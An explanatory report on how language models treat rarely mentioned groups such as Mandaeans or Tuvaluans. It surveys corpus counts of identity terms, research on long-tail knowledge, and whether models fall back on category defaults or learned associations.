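# How Language Models Treat Groups That Their Training Data Rarely Mentions

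## What does it mean for a group to be rare in a model's training data?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from an enormous amount of existing writing, much of it from the web, which covers some groups of people and animals far more than others. English web pages often mention Americans and Christians but rarely mention Tuvaluans or Mandaeans (a small religious community from Iraq and Iran). Animals differ in the same way, with many mentions of dogs and very few of lampreys. A model will still answer questions about the rarely mentioned groups, which raises the question of what shapes its answers when its training text contains so little about them.

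### How a model gets from web text to answers

Developers train a model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection of writing (a corpus). A pretrained model can continue a document but makes a poor assistant, so developers add post-training, the later stages that shape how it behaves in conversation. Many now add a stage between the two, called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase, typically one that mixes general text with specialised material such as code, mathematics and sample instructions.

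The *Olmo 3* (2025) report, on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, lists three post-training steps: imitation of sample answers, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion-parameter version, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens (word pieces) of pretraining, 150 billion of midtraining and 45 billion of post-training. Post-training thus used less than one percent as many tokens as pretraining. If a model's training data mentions Mandaeans, the mentions are most likely in the pretraining data.

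Preference tuning relies on preference data. As *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure, a human annotator looks at a prompt and two candidate answers and picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to turn such choices into a score for any answer. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices like this:

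P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if A leads by two points, its chance is about 88%. Further training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. The prompts may not cover a given group. If none of them concerns Mandaeans, the reward model still scores answers about Mandaeans, but those scores are based on comparisons on other subjects.

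### A value toward a group

*ROBBIE* (Esiobu, Tan and colleagues, 2023), a study of bias in pretrained models, gave the models openings such as "The Catholic grandmother worked as" and used a classifier to rate the continuations for regard, which is whether a text presents the person positively, neutrally or negatively. A name-swap test changes "Catholic" to "Mandaean" and keeps every other word the same. If the continuations become less flattering, the model values the two groups differently. The test works just as well with a prompt about a loan application or a rescue.

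A model's value toward a group is how much its outputs favour, credit, protect or give weight to that group when everything else in the prompt is equal. This definition concerns only outputs, so it doesn't assume that the model cares about the group.

If the swap does change the output, the model may be using a default category, giving the Mandaean grandmother whatever traits are typical of some broader class, perhaps "religious minority" or "Middle Eastern woman". Or it may be using a learned association between Mandaeans in particular and some trait or tone, acquired from the few texts that discuss them. If most of those texts concern persecution, the model may make the grandmother a refugee.

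### Counting mentions

Counting how often a group is mentioned requires the training corpus, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models but can get for open ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) chose the OLMo and Apertus families partly because their training data are public and their developers released copies of the models after each stage of post-training. The tools for counting have also improved. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, made 46 terabytes of internet text searchable for exact strings, and *The COUNT* (2026) was released with counts of short word sequences for all of Dolma 3, the corpus used to train Olmo 3.

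The simplest measure of rarity is the share of documents that contain a given word. Esiobu and colleagues measured this in several English corpora for words from HolisticBias, a list of several hundred identity terms. The largest corpus was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with 642 million documents. The overall column below weights each corpus by its number of documents, so it mostly reflects Common Crawl.

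| Term | Overall | Common Crawl | OpenWebText2 | English Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | 8.71% | 8.66% | 9.32% | 6.29% |
| black | 7.76% | 7.73% | 6.62% | 5.44% |
| female | 3.51% | 3.49% | 2.69% | 3.75% |
| christian | 3.35% | 3.35% | 2.09% | 3.04% |
| male | 2.72% | 2.70% | 2.24% | 2.50% |
| asian | 1.59% | 1.59% | 1.20% | 2.02% |
| muslim | 1.16% | 1.15% | 1.58% | 0.83% |
| hispanic | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.35% | 0.79% |
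| hindu | 0.37% | 0.36% | 0.35% | 0.52% |
| transgender | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.54% | 0.12% |

Rarity depends on the corpus. "Transgender" is more common than "hispanic" in OpenWebText2, while in Wikipedia "hispanic" is more than six times as common as "transgender". It is also relative. A share of 0.30% of Common Crawl is nearly two million documents, which is a great deal of reading about anybody. (Esiobu and colleagues, incidentally, found no strong evidence that a model's biases simply follow these frequencies.)

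Meta had made a similar count for the corpus of Llama 2, a model from 2023. Terms for gender and sex appeared in 5.91% of its documents. Of those documents, 50.0% contained "female" and 4.2% contained "transgender", or about 3.0% and 0.25% of the whole corpus, which is close to the ROBBIE figures. "American" appeared in 69.4% of the documents that named any nationality.

Both sets of published tables list only the most frequent terms, so they provide little information about very obscure groups. *TIDE* (2023), which built a lexicon of identity terms, drew on a coding scheme with about 650 ethnic groups and 1,500 religions. Most of these are presumably far rarer in training data than "hindu", and the tables don't include them.

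### What goes wrong with counts

The largest numbers in the table are the least trustworthy, because "white" and "black" mostly refer to colours, as Esiobu and colleagues suspected of their own figures. Meta left both words out of its published Llama 2 lists. *BeanCounter* (2024), a dataset of business documents, also dropped them, along with "straight", after a manual check showed that they usually meant something else. It kept "Christian", although that is also a first name. Dropping a word removes false matches from the count, but it also removes real mentions of the group.

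Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, kept ambiguous keywords and tried to separate their senses. They wrote a short definition for each of 97 keywords, had a large language model judge whether sample sentences from Common Crawl fitted the definition, and trained a small, fast classifier on those judgments. The classifier can distinguish "Asian visitors" from "Asian cuisine". Agreement between the two models averaged 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Human annotators agreed with one another about as well on a small set of keywords.

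A group may also go by several names, so a low count for one spelling of one name is weak evidence that the group is missing from the corpus. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), an audit of an image dataset, searched captions for each country's name, its adjective and common synonyms, so that "Holland" counted toward the Netherlands. *Counting Clues* (2025), which counted disease names, had to search for four written forms of each term because a capital letter or a leading space changed the result. Its search tool could detect two terms appearing together only within a window of 1,000 tokens, so it would miss a trait mentioned much later in a long document than the name.

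A simple count of mentions can be least accurate for the groups this report is about, and it can be too high as easily as too low. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) tested ways of assigning a sentence to a country. On ordinary web captions, string matching was right 90% of the time when it named a country, though it missed most of the captions that belonged to one. On sentences about cities in ten low-GDP countries, including Tuvalu, Kiribati and Botswana, it was right only 13% of the time, because place names can also be ordinary words or the names of other places. A method that first used a language model to pick out the place names, then looked them up in a geographical database, reached 95%.

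A group's label can also be rare because writers take the group for granted. In Common Crawl, 48% of documents contain "he" or a related form and only 27% contain "she", yet "female" is more common than "male". Esiobu and colleagues suggest that writers use "female" to flag a departure from an assumed male norm. Linguists call the assumed group unmarked. *Marked Personas* (2023), a study of stereotypes in generated text, cites earlier findings that whiteness and masculinity are unmarked in web data. Similarly, few pages state that somebody is not disabled, but that doesn't mean models have read little about such people. In this report, a group therefore counts as rarely mentioned only if its members also seldom appear without the label.

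### Tone

Two groups with the same count may keep very different company. Udagawa and colleagues measured this in a sample of over three million Common Crawl documents. Their basic score divides the probability of a word in sentences about one group by its average probability across comparable groups:

score(word, group) = p(word | group) / average of p(word | group) over all groups in the class

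The score alone was not very informative. For "arab", it mostly returned proper nouns and related terms such as "palestinian" and "lebanon". Adding regard, the tone expressed toward a group, meant that a word ranked highly only if it was both typical of the group and associated with a particular tone. The top words for "arab" then included "generosity" and "hospitality" on the positive side and "terrorist" and "bomb" on the negative, and a model can learn to associate the group with such words.

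Among the racial and ethnic terms, "white" received negative regard most often, in over 20% of sentences, with words like "supremacist" prominent. By contrast, *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an earlier study, averaged the sentiment of sentences that named various groups and found those with "black" more negative in every corpus it examined. The results most likely differ because one study measured regard and the other measured sentiment. A sentence reporting a police killing has negative sentiment but need not present the victim badly, and Udagawa and colleagues found "unarmed", "brutality" and "custody" among the words most typical of "black". Regard comes closer to capturing a value toward a group, but their regard classifier learned its labels from another language model, so it may have inherited that model's slant.

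### Wealth, language and filters

A group's size is a poor predictor of how often text mentions it. Basu and colleagues studied English captions for twenty everyday things, such as houses, roads and flags, in three image datasets. Of the captions that could be matched to a country, 48.0% were from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 3.8% from Africa and 1.8% from South America. The correlation between a country's frequency in the captions and its GDP was 0.82. In the largest English dataset, the correlation with population was 0.26.

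Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, found nearly the same link in five image-text datasets, with an average correlation of 0.78 between how often a country appears and its share of world GDP. They counted countries by string matching, which ranked Iceland first in one dataset, ahead of the United States. That dataset may contain many holiday photographs, or an Icelandic name may match an ordinary English string. Basu and colleagues, who had a language model read the captions, found that the United States and the United Kingdom ranked highest in the same dataset, although they looked only at captions for the twenty things in their study.

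A region's share of captions also depends greatly on their language. South America's share rose from 1.8% of English captions to 26.4% of Spanish ones. All of this evidence comes from captions, which are not the main training data for text models, and it covers countries rather than peoples. Still, the pattern is consistent enough that a large poor country seems more likely to be rare in training data than a small rich one.

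Developers can make a group even rarer when they clean the corpus. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four pretraining filters over Common Crawl sentences and kept those that at least one filter flagged. Of these sentences, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences about cisgender people. Two annotators read a sample of the flagged sentences and would have kept 88.5% of them. The comparison covers only flagged sentences, so it doesn't measure what fraction of all text about transgender people the filters remove, but it is a reason to count mentions after filtering rather than on the open web.

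### Three kinds of absence

A group may be missing from the pretraining text, so the model has little to learn from. It may be missing from the topics in the preference data, so no annotator ever compared two answers about it. Or its members may not be among the people who gave the preferences.

A group's absence among annotators gets the most attention. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) observes that many preference judgments come from a very small pool of people, sometimes inside the developer's own organisation. Even the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which was deliberately broad, drew its 3,603 annotators from five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The users whose conversations feed public chatbot datasets are no more representative. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600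 such conversations and found that 76.3% were in English, with one each in Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian.

It is harder to check which groups preference data mentions, because developers disclose so little about it. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found no figure for the volume of Google's preference data for Gemini and no statement about whether the data had been filtered. Public datasets do show that post-training does not always correct a skew from pretraining. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted American and British variants of the same words and found that the American forms were more common in all six pretraining corpora and all 21 post-training datasets they examined. In the preference, reward and safety data, the American share was 81%. A skew in which groups the data mentions could behave differently from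 a skew in spelling.

This section considers only absence from the pretraining text and from the subjects of preference data, because the question is how a model treats the groups it writes about. Who rates the answers is a separate matter. An annotator in India who never sees a prompt about Mandaeans adds nothing specific about them, and neither would a Mandaean annotator whose prompts were all about cooking. Lampreys can't rate answers, but they can appear in a corpus or a prompt.

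## How does the number of mentions affect what a model knows?

Most research on rare subjects in training data concerns facts, because researchers can easily mark a factual answer right or wrong, while a model's tone toward a group such as the Mandaeans is harder to mark. The main finding about facts, which has held up well, is that a model is more likely to answer a question correctly if many documents in its training text connect the subject of the question with the answer.

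### Counting the documents behind an answer

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the pretraining documents from which a model could have learned the answer to a given question. One of their example questions is which city the poet Dante was born in. A search for that exact wording would miss most of the useful documents, so they looked for every document that mentions both Dante and Florence.

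To find the relevant documents, the researchers used an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database. It can treat "Dante" and "Dante Alighieri" as one person and distinguish the city of Florence from people called Florence. They ran it on 2.1 terabytes of text from five pretraining datasets and on two large sets of trivia questions. If a question named several things, they used the one that appeared most often alongside the answer. The question's count of relevant documents was the number that named both that thing and the answer.

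Some documents that mention both names don't help answer the question. Kandpal and colleagues read one document for each of 300 questions and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some useful information.

Even with this rough count, accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The difficulty of the questions does not appear to explain this rise, because human annotators, who could see the background text, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents.

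Kandpal and colleagues then tested whether the documents were the cause. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a web corpus called C4. They picked 100 questions from each frequency range, deleted all the documents relevant to them, and trained a second model on what remained. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The deletion made little difference on questions that originally had few, because both models did badly on them.

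The experiment makes it unlikely that the questions alone explain the correlation. But it doesn't isolate the effect of a single fact, because the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, and deleting every page that mentions both Dante and Florence also removes much other information about Dante.

*What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) describes a more tightly controlled experiment. Lu and Zhang invented 20,000 people, wrote biographies of them, and mixed the biographies into ordinary web text so that some people appeared once and others up to 256 times. Because they assigned the number of appearances themselves, it was clearly the cause of the differences in what the models learned. Their small models, with about 40 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 appearances. A large model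 would have different thresholds.

They also found that using less precise arithmetic, which takes less computation, raised the models' average prediction error by only about 2%, but the models then needed to see a fact about 1.5 times as often to learn it. A developer who tracks only the average error could therefore miss the loss of rare facts.

### Why mentions of the subject alone are not enough

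Kandpal and colleagues also counted the documents that mention a question's subject and, separately, those that mention its answer. Both counts correlated with accuracy across all questions, because well-known subjects tend to appear alongside many other things. But among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents, neither count predicted accuracy. A thousand pages about Mandaean refugees would teach a model little about the Ginza Rabba, the Mandaeans' main scripture, unless some of those pages mentioned it.

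Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, found a similar pattern inside models. When a model reads "Miles Davis plays the", it represents the name as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and transforms that vector layer by layer until it can predict "trumpet". The full computation is complicated, but for some relations a simple formula gives nearly the same result:

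o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the vector for the subject (Miles Davis) at a middle layer, and o is the final vector, from which the model predicts the object (trumpet). W is a table of numbers and b is a fixed vector. If the same W and b also turn the vector for Cat Stevens into one from which the model predicts "guitar", and work for most other musicians, then the model has a linear representation of the relation "plays the instrument".

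Merullo and colleagues estimated W and b for each relation from eight examples by measuring how small changes to s affected o and averaging the results. They then tested whether the model's predictions followed the formula. They edited the vector for Miles Davis so that the formula gave "guitar", and checked whether the model also predicted "guitar". The share of such edits that succeed is the relation's causality score.

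The researchers ran this test on 24 factual relations, such as a country's largest city or a company's chief executive. They repeated it at eight points during the training of two OLMo models and counted how often each subject and object had appeared together in the training text so far. They also tested GPT-J, an older open model, at the end of its training.

The causality score was reliably above 0.9 once the subject-object pairs in a relation had appeared together often enough, an average of about 1,000 times for the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion) and 4,000 for the OLMo model with 1 billion. Whether a relation reached that number early or late in training made little difference. Causality correlated more strongly with how often subject and object appeared together (0.82) than with mentions of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59). This is probably because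 a model learns to connect "Miles Davis" with "trumpet" when it has to predict one from a passage containing the other, and a passage about his clothes doesn't train that connection.

A model can know a fact without representing the relation linearly. The larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star appeared with its constellation only about 21 times on average and the relation's causality score was just 44%. The thresholds therefore show when a relation becomes linear, which is a stricter condition than getting the answer right.

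Merullo and colleagues also used measurements of this kind to estimate how often an object's name occurred in the training text. About 70% of their estimates for OLMo were within a factor of ten of the true count, but some were badly wrong, including one for the constellation Boötes that was 346 times too high. Outsiders could use this method on models whose developers release the parameters but not the data.

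### Do larger and newer models fix the problem?

Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose only slowly as models got larger. By extending the trend for questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, they estimated that BLOOM would need about 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy on those questions. They also expected little benefit from more web text, because the same facts are rare in different corpora. When they ranked questions by number of relevant documents in each of five datasets, the correlation between any two rankings was between 0.87 and 0.97.

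In a study of 38 newer models, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 models of known size, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, this formula explained about 60% of the variation in quality:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is a function that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. According to the formula, a tenfold increase in model size raises the score about as much as a 1,600-fold increase in the number of works. A model with 405 billion parameters should score about 0.81 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.35 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

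DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model Smith and colleagues tested, scored 0.90 and 0.43 on those two topics. They estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek has, to reach 0.90 on the rarer one. Comparing these two topics probably exaggerates the effect of frequency, because naming ten real references is harder when only 32 exist, however well a model has learned them. Across all 24 topics, DeepSeek's scores had almost no correlation with the number of works (0.02), perhaps because most were already close to the maximum.

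Newer models may also have learned many of the rare facts that they get wrong. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the missing word and asked it to continue, or asked a question right after the passage. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked ordinary questions without the passage, some of them in reverse. For example, they might ask where Oasis played their first show, and also which band played its first show at that club.

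Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of facts from the least-viewed fifth. But it could recall 84.6% of the stored facts from the most-viewed pages and only 63.3% from the least-viewed. Letting the model reason before answering raised its recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular facts by 11.3.

Kandpal and colleagues measured only whether answers were right, so the models may have stored some of the facts they got wrong but failed to recall them. But facts on Wikipedia are easier for a model to learn than most, because developers value the site as training data and other websites copy it. A model may never store a fact that appears only on two village websites.

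### How rare facts get lost

*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) surveys the ways a model can fail to learn a rare fact or fail to produce it later. The simplest is a weak training signal. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters slightly to improve its predictions on the current text. A common fact gets many of these adjustments, while a rare fact gets only a few, which later training on unrelated text may overwrite.

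An experiment at Apple supports the idea of overwriting. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) asked a model with 1.4 billion parameters for the atomic numbers of chemical elements. The model was right only 17% of the time on the 20% of elements that its training text mentioned least. They then added a bank of extra parameters, divided into blocks by subject so that only documents on similar subjects changed the same block. Attaching the relevant blocks made the model about 10% larger and raised its accuracy on those elements to 83%. The full bank was much larger than the blocks attached at any one time, so some of the gain may come from extra storage rather than protection against overwriting.

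Commoner facts can also interfere with a rare one when the model tries to recall it. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions (the separate numbers in each vector), so the vectors for different concepts partly overlap. Smith and colleagues write what the model gets back when it looks up concept i as:

r_i = v_i · v_i + Σ v_i · v_j

The first term is the signal from the concept itself, which gets stronger with more mentions. The sum adds up the concept's overlaps with every other concept j, which act as noise. Each overlap is typically about 1/√N for N dimensions, so halving it takes four times as many dimensions. A rare concept has a weak signal, so it is the first to be lost in the noise. Smith and colleagues present this as the idea behind their formula and don't claim to have proved it.

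When the specific fact is missing, training still rewards a likely guess. In an example from Badhe and colleagues, a model asked about a particular person born in eighteenth-century France may use a default category and say that the person was a peasant, because most people there were.

A model can favor a name simply because it has seen that name more often. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models to answer comparison questions, such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country they had seen more often, in this case France. Later they tended to choose by position in the question, and finally, given enough practice examples, by actual size. When Chan and colleagues selected text so that countries appeared about equally often, the early preference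 for frequent names became much weaker, which shows that uneven frequency had caused most of it. The same phases appeared in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, though not for every task.

The early guess is reasonable, since larger countries do tend to get more mentions. But it never quite disappeared in the small models, which stayed more accurate when the right answer was also the more frequent name. Finished models have a similar weakness. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) describes a test of 22 models on multiple-choice questions in which only the fame of the wrong options varied. Accuracy changed a great deal, because the models often chose a famous wrong answer over an obscure right one.

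Post-training and the way a model chooses its words can cause further losses. Badhe and colleagues describe how models learn in post-training to hedge or give bland answers about obscure subjects. They also describe how common settings for generating text discard unlikely words, which may include the right answer. Loosening those settings wouldn't rescue many rare facts. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examines errors in which a model gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 95%. In such errors by Mistral-7B, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked 42nd among possible next tokens for obscure facts and 6th for common ones.

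### When very frequent names do worse

Badhe and colleagues also blame tokenization, the step that splits text into the pieces a model reads. Common words usually stay whole, while rare names break into fragments that carry little meaning on their own. However, *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (Naous and Xu, 2025) found that among Arabic place names, models did worst on those that stayed whole.

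Naous and Xu collected 58,086 names of foods, places, people and other things associated with Arab or Western culture, in both Arabic and English. They put the names into real social media posts and asked models to pick them out, for example to say which dish a post was about. For the Arab names, they compared accuracy with how often each name occurred in a large web corpus. Models did best on names with roughly 1,000 to 100,000 occurrences. They did worse on many names with fewer than ten occurrences. They also did worse on names with more than a million, and this drop at high frequencies was much steeper in Arabic than in English.

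Many of the very frequent names are also ordinary words. The dish name makloube can also mean "flipped", and the name of the Moroccan town Ouazzane looks the same as the Persian word for "weight". On frequent Arab place names that were also ordinary words, the largest models barely reached 70% accuracy, while most models came close to 90% on the others. The difficulty mostly disappeared in English, where these names have no second meaning. A name that the tokenizer doesn't split looks the same as the ordinary word, which probably explains the tokenization result.

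This exception to the general rule is weaker than it looks. Naous and Xu counted strings of letters, so their count for Ouazzane includes every Persian sentence about weight, and a model may have read very little about the town. The counts for "white" and "black" are also inflated by other meanings. Naous and Xu also tested whether a model could recognise a name in a text it was given, which is different from remembering facts about the thing named.

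### Looking up rare facts

A model doesn't have to remember a rare fact if it can look it up. In retrieval, a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, most of all for rare facts. The models then did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, just as people had. An ordinary keyword search that supplied three paragraphs also improved accuracy most for rare facts, although it was slightly worse at finding those facts than common ones.

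Retrieval can't find information that nobody has written down or that is missing from the collection it searches. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) covers two systems that use reference texts to answer questions about images. One system answered 74.3% of questions correctly when the subject had one of the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, and 41.2% when it had one of the least-viewed. Of 1,200 failures reviewed, 26% involved subjects missing from the reference collection.

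Developers can also add text about rare subjects during training. *AFCS* (2026) describes passages that a model writes from individual facts in Wikipedia. When these passages replaced 5 billion of the 100 billion tokens in a midtraining run for Olmo 3, accuracy on a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects rose from 23.2% to 26.1%. This method also requires that somebody has already written about the subject.

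### From facts to values

Kandpal and colleagues left open whether their findings apply beyond factual questions, but some of them probably apply to a model's values toward a group. Weak training signals and interference from more common concepts should affect any association a model learns, including one between a group and a trait. How often the group and the trait appear together should matter too. If the training text mentions Mandaeans 5,000 times but calls them generous only twice, the model is unlikely to have learned that they are generous. This is an inference, because none of the studies above tested it for values.

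The main difference is that a fact usually has one right answer. Every accurate document about Dante's birthplace pushes a model toward Florence. Fifty documents about a small people might include an admiring travel article, a crime report and a census table, and the model's tone toward that people is something like an average over all of them. With so few documents, the average depends heavily on which ones happened to be in the corpus. Suppose each document has a tone score between −1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.7. The average of 10 randomly chosen documents would typically be off by about 0.22, and the average of 1,000 by about 0.02. (A careful statistician would pull the first average toward that of similar groups, which is called shrinkage.)

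The contrast isn't absolute, because some factual questions also have more than one acceptable answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) introduces 1,094 questions about rarely covered facts to test whether a model can recover the different verified accounts that sources give. A tone toward a group is more like the answers to these questions than like Dante's birthplace, which has a single correct answer.

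Defaults are also harder to detect in values than in facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the example of the year an organisation was founded. General knowledge might narrow it to about 500 possible years, but a guess among those will almost always be wrong, and anyone can check it. If a model writes about a little-known island people in its usual tone for island peoples, the result may be close to what documents about them would have taught it, so the output alone won't show whether the model learned from such documents or fell back on a default.

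We also can't assume that the thresholds for facts apply to values. Merullo and colleagues studied only factual relations. They noted that models associate pilots with men, but that this association doesn't lead to one particular word the way France leads to Paris. A model might need fewer mentions to learn a hostile tone than to learn a single fact, because many different words, such as "bomb", "extremist" and "terrorist", can convey that tone. It might just as well need more if documents conflict. Naous and Xu left the causes of sentiment and stereotypes for later work.

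A model can store a fact but fail to recall it, so a name-swap test that uses only one kind of prompt could miss a learned association with a rare group. Gemini 3 Pro could often complete a passage about an obscure subject and still fail a plain question about it. Similarly, an association might not show up in a loan application that only names the group, but appear in a prompt that resembles the news stories the model learned it from. Retrieval wouldn't solve this problem as it does for facts, because no single paragraph contains the correct tone toward Mandaeans, and the pages a search finds will have their own tone.

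## What would a default and a learned association each predict?

Suppose a model has read five documents, most of them hostile, about a small island people, and thousands of friendly documents about islanders in general. If the model relies on a learned association, it will write about this people in a hostile tone. If it falls back on a default category, it will write about them about as warmly as it does about other islanders. Its tone could also fall somewhere in between, and statisticians have a standard formula for combining the two kinds of evidence.

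### Mixing the group with its category

The formula for shrinkage is:

estimate = (n·x + k·m) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of mentions of the group, x is the average tone of those mentions on a scale from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly), and m is the average tone toward the whole category. The weight k, measured in mentions, sets how much the category average counts. When n equals k, the estimate is halfway between x and m.

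With x = −0.5, m = +0.1 and k = 50, the estimate for a group with five mentions is (5 × −0.5 + 50 × 0.1) / 55, or about +0.05. This is slightly favorable even though the texts about the group are hostile. The table also gives estimates for groups with more mentions, and for x and m with their signs reversed.

| Mentions (n) | Hostile texts, friendly category (x = −0.5, m = +0.1) | Friendly texts, hostile category (x = +0.5, m = −0.1) |
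|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 50 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| 500 | −0.45 | +0.45 |

The default protects the group in the middle column, and more mentions lead to worse treatment. It harms the group in the right-hand column, because the estimate is slightly hostile even though the few texts about that group praise it, so more mentions would help.

A statistician would set k by dividing the variance in tone among documents about one group by the variance in average tone among the groups in the category. If documents have a standard deviation of 0.7 and groups have one of 0.1, k is about 49. If groups differ more, with a standard deviation of 0.3, k is only about 5, and five documents count for about half of the estimate. A default is therefore most reasonable when the groups in a category are alike.

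All of this is an illustration, not a finding about transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer doesn't store a value of k or carry out this calculation, but it might behave roughly as if it did, perhaps with a different k for each category.

### Why a network might learn the category first

People extend what they know about one kind of animal to others, which psychologists call category-based induction. In *Category-based induction*, Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990) studied what makes such inferences convincing, such as the inference that all bears love onions because grizzly bears do. Similarity matters a lot. People who learn that robins have sesamoid bones expect sparrows to have them too, but are much less sure about whales.

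Whether people extend a property from one group to another also depends on the kind of property, one of the main topics in Heit's (2000) review, *Properties of inductive reasoning*. Someone who learns that the people of one island live by fishing may expect the same of the next island, but wouldn't expect the next island's people to have won a famous lawsuit because the first island's people had. It isn't obvious whether a hostile tone is more like living by fishing or winning a lawsuit.

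Language models make similar inferences. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) tested whether models extend a new property of a category to its members, for example from birds to sparrows. The models were more likely to do so when the category and the member were both related and very similar. A default may therefore be a matter of degree. A model might apply what it has learned about Middle Eastern minorities to Mandaeans only to the extent that it represents Mandaeans as typical of those minorities.

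Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out why a network would learn a category before it learns the differences between members. They studied a very simple network that receives an item and predicts its properties. In one example the items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The two animals can move, and each item also has one property of its own (the canary can fly, for instance). The correlations between items and properties can be broken down into separate distinctions, such as animal versus plant and bird versus fish, each with a strength s. Starting from almost no knowledge, the network learns a distinction in a time of about:

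t ≈ (τ / s) · ln(s / ε)

Here τ depends on the speed of training and ε is the small value from which learning starts. A distinction that is twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. The distinction between animals and plants explains more of the data than the one between birds and fish, so the network learns it first.

This order produces temporary errors. At one stage the network has learned that canaries and salmon are both animals but can't yet tell birds from fish, so it predicts more strongly that a salmon can fly. The error shrinks once the network learns the difference. Every item in this example appears equally often. A rarer item would contribute less to the correlations, so the distinctions that set it apart would presumably be weaker and take longer to learn. A language model might therefore finish training while still attributing other groups' traits to a rarely mentioned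 people.

The same theory covers entirely new items. If the network learns only that a "blick" can move, it will also give the blick other properties that it represents similarly to movement, such as having legs. But a network can learn a category only if the category is coherent, meaning that its members share enough properties that other things lack. Among 1,000 items with 1,600 possible properties, a network can learn a category of 40 items that tend to share 40 properties. "Island nation" probably meets this requirement easily, but "minority" may not, because the groups it covers have little in common.

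This theory gives a plausible reason to expect defaults, but it describes a network much simpler than a language model. Saxe and colleagues note that their network can't handle anything that depends on context, as the tone of a text heavily does. In loosely related work on real models, *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) reports that social biases appear early in pretraining and then level off, as one would expect if models learn broad distinctions first. However, it used standard stereotype tests, which mostly concern well-known groups.

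### When the smaller group looks worse

A group's rarity can also affect how people judge it, even when no default category is involved. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologists David Hamilton and Robert Gifford had people read 39 statements about the behaviour of members of two groups. Eighteen statements about the larger group described good behaviour and eight described bad behaviour. The smaller group had nine good and four bad, so bad behaviour made up 31% of the statements about each group. Costello and Watts (2019), in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, calculate from the original data that participants put the share of bad behaviour at 34% for the larger group and 44% for the smaller one. Participants also liked the smaller group less. In a second experiment, where most of the behaviour was bad, they judged the smaller group more favourably than the larger one.

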